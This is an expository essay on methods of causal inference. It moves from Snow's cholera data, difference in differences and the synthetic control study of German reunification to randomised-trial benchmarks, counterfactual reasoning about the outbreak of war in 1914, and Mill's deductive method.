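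When cholera returned in July 1854, Snow obtained the addresses of the dead and went from house to house to find out which company supplied the water. Many tenants didn't know, because the landlord paid the bill. Snow took samples home and added silver nitrate, which forms a white solid with salt. Southwark and Vauxhall water contained about forty times as much salt as Lambeth water, so he could tell them apart at a glance.

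In the first four weeks, cholera killed 286 people in the 40,046 houses with Southwark and Vauxhall water and 14 in the 26,107 houses with Lambeth water. That is 71 deaths per 10,000 houses against 5. The gap later narrowed, and Snow gave a sensible reason: people ate and drank away from home, and also caught the disease from one another. From late August to mid-October the counts were 2,353 and 302, or about 588 and 116 per 10,000 houses. (Snow printed 573 for the first rate, apparently a slip in the division.)

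The comparison between these rates is less fair than Snow's description suggests. He knew how many houses each company supplied in total but not how many in each district, so Southwark and Vauxhall's total includes districts that it served alone, where its customers had no Lambeth neighbours. Some of those districts were poor and crowded, and crowding helped cholera to spread. But in 1849 crowded Westminster and wealthy Belgrave, which had the same water company, lost 68 and 28 people in 10,000. That difference is too small to explain a death rate thirteen times as high.

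Snow did not know what organism caused cholera, but his finding also gave him a way to prevent most cases, which was to keep sewage out of the water. This was tested by accident in 1866, when the East London Water Company let contaminated water into its supply and London's last large cholera epidemic mainly affected the company's customers.

### Before and after, with a group left alone

In early August 1854 Millbank Prison switched from Thames water to a well, and its cholera ceased three or four days later. Snow reported this in support of his theory, but outbreaks also end by themselves, and nobody knows how long this one would have lasted on Thames water. A before-and-after comparison is much stronger with a second group that goes through the same period without the change.

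Let A₀ and A₁ be the results before and after for the group that undergoes the change, and B₀ and B₁ the results for the group left alone. Then

effect = (A₁ − A₀) − (B₁ − B₀)

Economists call this difference in differences. The table gives an example: deaths per 10,000 people, calculated from Snow's counts of deaths by district and the population in the 1851 census.

| Districts supplied by | 1849 | 1854 | Change |
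|---|---|---|---|
| Southwark and Vauxhall only | 135 | 147 | +12 |
| Both companies | 130 | 85 | −45 |

The estimated effect of Lambeth's move is −45 − 12 = −57, or 57 fewer deaths per 10,000 people. The effect on those who drank the cleaner water was larger, because many households in the second group of districts still bought from Southwark and Vauxhall.

The formula supplies the number that Holland said nobody can observe by assuming that, without the move, deaths in the shared districts would also have risen by 12, from 130 to 142. Economists call this assumption parallel trends. The two groups may differ in poverty, height or anything else, as long as those differences affect deaths equally in both years. This is a much weaker requirement than Mill's, which was that two nations be alike in everything except their tariffs.

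Researchers usually test the assumption by checking whether the two groups changed in parallel in earlier years. Snow's table has only one epidemic before the change, which gives a starting level but no earlier trend. Even a long record of parallel change doesn't rule out something else that affected only one group at the same time as the supposed cause.

The answer can also depend on whether one compares differences or ratios. Suppose deaths rise from 100 to 200 in one town, and from 10 to 20 in another that has cleaned its water. The formula subtracts one increase from the other, so it implies that clean water prevented 90 deaths. But deaths doubled in both towns, so comparing ratios implies that clean water had no effect. Snow's districts started with almost the same level of deaths, so both methods give nearly the same result.

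### A West Germany that never reunified

Finding a comparison group is harder when the change affects a whole country. In October 1990 West Germany absorbed East Germany, where income per head was about a third as high. No other rich country had followed a similar economic path until then and avoided such a change. In *Comparative Politics and the Synthetic Control Method* (2011, revised 2015), Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller therefore constructed a comparison by averaging several countries.

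Their method, synthetic control, gives each comparison country a weight. No weight can be negative, and together they must add up to one. A computer looks for the weights that make the average most like West Germany before 1990, and pays most attention to the characteristics that best predict income. In the published version it chose five countries out of sixteen, so the estimated effect in any year is

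effect = West German income − (0.42 × Austria + 0.22 × United States + 0.16 × Japan + 0.11 × Switzerland + 0.09 × Netherlands)

where each name stands for that country's income per head. The *Supplementary Appendix to Erratum* (2025) shows how well the average matched West Germany before reunification.

| Before 1990 | West Germany | Synthetic West Germany | Average of the 16 countries |
|---|---|---|---|
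| Income per head (dollars) | 15,809 | 15,802 | 15,038 |
| Investment rate | 27.0 | 27.0 | 25.7 |
| Trade openness | 56.8 | 56.9 | 35.3 |
| Schooling | 55.5 | 55.2 | 44.4 |
| Inflation (%) | 2.6 | 3.5 | 5.7 |

Inflation matches least well because West Germany had the lowest rate of all, and no average of higher rates can equal it. An ordinary regression can force a match, but only by giving small negative weights to some countries, including Greece and Portugal, which means subtracting a fraction of their figures from the rest.

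Income per head in real and synthetic West Germany matches from 1960 until about 1992, when the paths separate. Abadie and colleagues argue that two economies are unlikely to follow the same path for thirty years unless they are also alike in ways nobody has measured. In their draft, they estimated an average loss of about $1,400 a person each year and found synthetic West Germany 11 per cent richer than the real one by 2003. The published figures were about $1,600 and 12 per cent.

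Abadie and colleagues ran placebo tests to see whether the method would find an effect where there was none. They first pretended that reunification had happened in 1970 or 1980, and the real and synthetic West Germany stayed close after the false date. Then they pretended that it had happened in each of the other countries in turn. Some of these showed gaps as large as West Germany's, but their synthetic versions had fitted badly from the start. Switzerland, for example, was the richest country for most of the period, so no average of the others could reproduce it. They therefore divided each country's error after 1990 by its error before, and West Germany had the highest ratio.

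If someone had picked the reunified country at random from the seventeen, the chance of picking the one with the highest ratio would be 1 in 17, or 5.9 per cent. With so few countries, the result can't meet Fisher's 5 per cent convention, however large the loss was.

Other researchers have found weak points in the study. Klößner, Kaul and colleagues (2018), in *Comparative politics and the synthetic control method revisited*, got slightly different weights when they changed the software or the order of the countries. The estimated loss hardly changed, but they could confirm it with a more standard version of the method only when they included the United States. Francis (2025), in *A Replication of "Comparative Politics and the Synthetic Control Method"*, noticed that the income figures labeled as 2002 dollars were actually in each year's own dollars. Abadie and colleagues corrected the label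 in an *Erratum* (2025) and reported nearly identical results after adjusting for inflation.

Francis's other objections are harder to answer. Comparisons of income between countries depend on which year's prices statisticians use. Francis repeated the study with each of the 44 possible years, and the result was significant in only 8 cases, even at the looser 10 per cent level. Francis also objected that Abadie and colleagues had left out countries that did badly in the 1990s. They had excluded Finland and Sweden because of the countries' banking crises, and the draft reports that both get a weight of zero when included. But those countries could still matter in the placebo tests, where a deep Finnish slump might have rivalled West Germany's loss.

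In *Are the Effects of Finland's Carbon Tax on Transport Emissions Robust*, Fernando reproduced an estimate that Finland's carbon tax had cut transport emissions substantially, but found that the estimate depended entirely on including Luxembourg among the comparison countries.

West Germany probably lost income through reunification, since it paid for large transfers to the east, but the size of the loss is much less certain. The 12 per cent estimate also includes the effects of anything else that set West Germany apart after 1990. In addition, reunification may have helped or harmed the economy of neighbouring Austria, which has the largest weight in the comparison.

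### Methods tested against a randomised trial

In 1986 the American economist Robert LaLonde tested methods of this kind on a programme whose effect had already been measured in a trial. In the 1970s the National Supported Work programme offered up to a year of training to people with very poor job prospects, such as former prisoners and long-term welfare recipients. The organisers randomly assigned about half of the people in the study to a control group. LaLonde estimated that the programme raised men's later yearly earnings by about $886 and women's by about $851.

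LaLonde then replaced the control group with people from two national surveys. He adjusted for differences using economists' usual methods, including before-and-after comparisons, to see whether he could recover the trial's result. Imbens and Xu (2024) report in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* that the estimates varied widely and many were large and negative, as if training had made people poorer.

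The surveyed men were too unlike the trainees. They had earned about $14,000 or $19,000 in 1975, depending on the survey, while the men in the trial had earned about $3,000. Before-and-after comparisons had another problem, which economists call Ashenfelter's dip. People often enter training after an unusually bad year. Part of the later rise in their earnings is a recovery that would have happened without the training, so their earnings would not have moved in parallel with other people's.

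In 1999 Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba reported much better estimates, close to the trial's. They studied the men whose 1974 earnings were on record, for whom the trial showed a gain of $1,794. From the surveys they kept only men who resembled the trainees, as measured by propensity score, the estimated probability that someone with a given man's characteristics would be in the programme.

Imbens and Xu reanalysed the same data with ten methods. Before any adjustment, these trainees earned $8,497 less than the men in one survey and $15,204 less than the men in the other. With the first survey, most modern methods came close to the true figure. All the estimates clustered around it once Imbens and Xu removed people who had no close counterpart in the other group. With the second survey, the estimates were all negative after the same step, while the trial showed a small gain. The methods also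 mostly failed on LaLonde's original, larger group of men.

A researcher without a trial wouldn't know which of these situations she was in, but she could have detected the problem with a placebo test. Training that began after 1975 can't have changed what people earned in 1975, so its estimated effect on those earnings should be zero. Instead, every method produced a large negative effect with both surveys. The surveyed men differed from the trainees in some way that wasn't recorded, and the good estimates from the first survey were probably partly luck. Imbens and Xu contrast this with a study of lottery winners in Massachusetts, which had six years of earlier earnings for each player and easily passed its placebo test.

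Comparisons with randomized trials have found that such methods sometimes match the trial's result. The evidence about countries is thinner. Nobody can repeat LaLonde's test on the West German estimate, because reunification was not assigned at random. Placebo tests are the only check of this kind available, and a method can pass them and still be wrong.

### Why did war break out in 1914?

Some events have no group of similar cases to average. In a 1906 essay, the sociologist Max Weber described how historians reason about such events. To judge whether one thing caused another, they imagine the first absent or different, then use general knowledge of how people behave to work out what would have followed. Weber's example was the battle of Marathon in 490 BC, where the Athenians defeated a Persian army. The Persians had supported priestly rule among some of the peoples they governed, so Greece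 under Persian rule might have developed a much more religious culture. If so, the Athenian victory was a cause of the culture that Greece did develop.

Weber also distinguished an adequate cause, which would tend to produce a result of that kind under many circumstances, from a chance cause, which produces it only through an unusual combination of circumstances. In March 1848 two shots outside the royal palace in Berlin set off street fighting. Weber thought that conditions in the city would have led to an uprising anyway, so the shots explain little beyond its timing.

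The political scientist James Fearon made the method more explicit in "Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science" (1991). A researcher with too few cases to compare can add imagined ones, under two conditions. She must state the principle that leads from the imagined change to the imagined result, and the change must be compatible with everything else she keeps fixed, which philosophers call cotenability. Fearon later added that such claims are credible only when cause and effect are close together in time, with few steps between them.

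On 28 June 1914 a Bosnian Serb shot Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne. Five weeks later most of Europe was at war. One proposed cause is the "blank cheque", Germany's promise of support to Austria-Hungary on 5 and 6 July. One way to test this is to ask whether Austria-Hungary would have attacked Serbia without it.

Historians can follow the steps from cause to effect in documents, which political scientists call process tracing. The promise could have been a cause only if it reached Vienna before the decision for war, and it did. The Austrian ambassador reported the German emperor's assurance by telegram on 5 July, and the ministers met to discuss war on 7 July. Austria-Hungary sent Serbia an ultimatum on 23 July and declared war on 28 July.

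Second, the promise should appear in the ministers' reasoning. In the surviving minutes of 7 July, the foreign minister, Leopold Berchtold, opens by reporting Germany's unconditional support. The Hungarian prime minister, István Tisza, opposed an immediate attack and gave way a week later. The minutes are a more decisive kind of trace, like those Cleland says geologists look for. But Berchtold might have wanted war regardless and mentioned Germany only to persuade Tisza.

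A rough calculation shows how much such a document is worth. Suppose that a historian begins with even odds that the promise mattered. She thinks the minutes would contain such a passage nine times in ten if it did, and three times in ten if it didn't. Seeing the passage multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.3, which makes them three to one. (The figures are invented, and another historian might choose others.)

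The strongest evidence that German support mattered in July 1914 comes from the year before. Austria-Hungary's chief of staff, Conrad von Hötzendorf, had repeatedly pressed for war with Serbia. In February 1913 Germany's chancellor advised against it, and Austria-Hungary held back. It did so because Russia was likely to defend Serbia, and a weaker power generally avoids fighting a stronger one alone. The comparison isn't fully controlled, since the archduke's murder came only in 1914, but Austria-Hungary probably would not have attacked that July without German support.

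The 1913 episode also helps with cotenability. The same German leaders had restrained their ally once, so a historian can imagine them doing so again without changing much else. The historian would find it far harder to imagine European generals without their common belief that whoever attacked first would win. That belief had shaped war plans and armies for years, so a Europe without it would have been different in many ways before 1914.

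Whether a great war would have come later anyway is a separate question. Some historians think the rivalry between the alliances would have led to war on another occasion, much as Weber thought the Berlin uprising would have happened anyway. Others reply that the archduke had himself argued against war with Serbia and that several earlier crises had passed without a great war. By Fearon's later condition, nobody can say much about this, because an imagined 1916 is too many steps removed from 1914.

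### Can anything check a counterfactual?

The historian E. H. Carr dismissed speculation about what might have happened as a "parlour game". The objection has force because nobody can observe a Europe in which Germany refused. A historian who believes that the alliances made war inevitable will imagine a war, and one who blames a few reckless men will imagine peace. Each uses the theory in dispute to supply the missing evidence. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow found signs of this in experiments, where experts more readily accepted alternative outcomes that suited their general views of history. Imagining alternatives in detail also made them seem more likely to the experts.

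Fearon replies that people who avoid asking what would have happened otherwise still assume an answer. Saying that the blank cheque caused the war normally implies that there would have been no war without it, though not always, since a second cause might have started the war anyway. It is better to state the claim openly so that others can challenge it.

Historians can also check parts of a counterfactual, though never the whole. The argument about the blank cheque would have failed if the ambassador's telegram had arrived after the decision for war. Historians can test the principle about weak powers against many other crises. These checks, like Vico's understanding from inside, work well for what a handful of ministers would have done within a month but poorly for what a continent would have done within a decade.

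### What Mill proposed instead

Mill argued that no comparison of nations could reveal the effect of a tariff. He proposed instead to start from what is known about people, work out what each cause tends to do, and check the conclusions against history. He called this the concrete deductive method and modeled it on astronomy. Astronomers use the known laws of motion and gravity to calculate where the planets should be, then check by observation, so they don't need a second solar system for comparison.

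Britain's Corn Laws, which taxed imported grain, are an example. People prefer a greater gain to a smaller one, so merchants import less grain when a tax reduces their profit. Grain becomes scarcer and more expensive at home. Landowners gain, people who buy bread lose, and farmers plough poor land that would be unprofitable without the tax. Each step follows from ordinary motives and the circumstances of the country.

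This gives only the direction of one influence. Mill wrote that a science of society "cannot be a science of positive predictions, but only of tendencies". He argued that if mathematicians can't calculate exactly how three bodies move under each other's gravity, nobody will calculate the result of a thousand causes acting on a nation at once. The conclusions also hold only where their assumptions are true. English economists assumed that shopkeepers compete hard for money, and Mill thought this true only of Britain and the United States. Where shopkeepers care more for their ease, the economist has to redo the reasoning with the new facts.

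Mill proposes checking causal claims about history indirectly. The Corn Laws are a single case, and their effects are mixed with those of everything else that was happening. But the same reasoning also leads to predictions about other countries and periods, and each correct one adds some support. Before trusting a theory about a country's future, he says, we should ask whether it could have predicted that country's present state. Anything it can't explain is a sign that some fact or law is missing.

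Later history allows a test of this sort. After Britain repealed the Corn Laws in 1846, the price of wheat did not fall much for about thirty years. Harvests, wars and a growing population could all have hidden the repeal's tendency to lower it. Then railways and steamships brought cheap grain from the American prairies, and by the mid-1890s the British price had more than halved. Germany and France put new taxes on imported grain, and their prices stayed above Britain's, as the theory implies. One simple account of merchants' motives fits all three countries, though this isn't a controlled comparison.

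The test was fairly easy because a tax affects prices in few steps. Mill admitted that for broad questions, such as how whole societies develop, there are too many causes to reason forward from human nature. For these, he would start with patterns found in history and then ask whether the laws of human nature explain them. This reversed order uses both kinds of evidence, but it is riskier because someone who already knows the pattern can usually think of a motive to explain it.

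Mill's method is most useful for deciding what to carry over from a single case. Suppose the two Koreas prepare to reunite. The West German estimate of 12 per cent cannot be used to predict the cost, because West Germans outnumbered East Germans by about four to one and were about three times as rich, while South Koreans outnumber North Koreans by about two to one and are richer by a far larger factor. But economists know some of the steps by which the costs arose in Germany. Eastern wages rose quickly towards western levels while eastern factories still produced much less per worker, so many factories closed, and western taxpayers supported those who lost their jobs. The motives of employers and workers in Korea would probably have similar effects. A government could therefore plan to let wages rise more slowly, although low wages in the north would then lead more people to move south, and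 nobody could say in advance how many.
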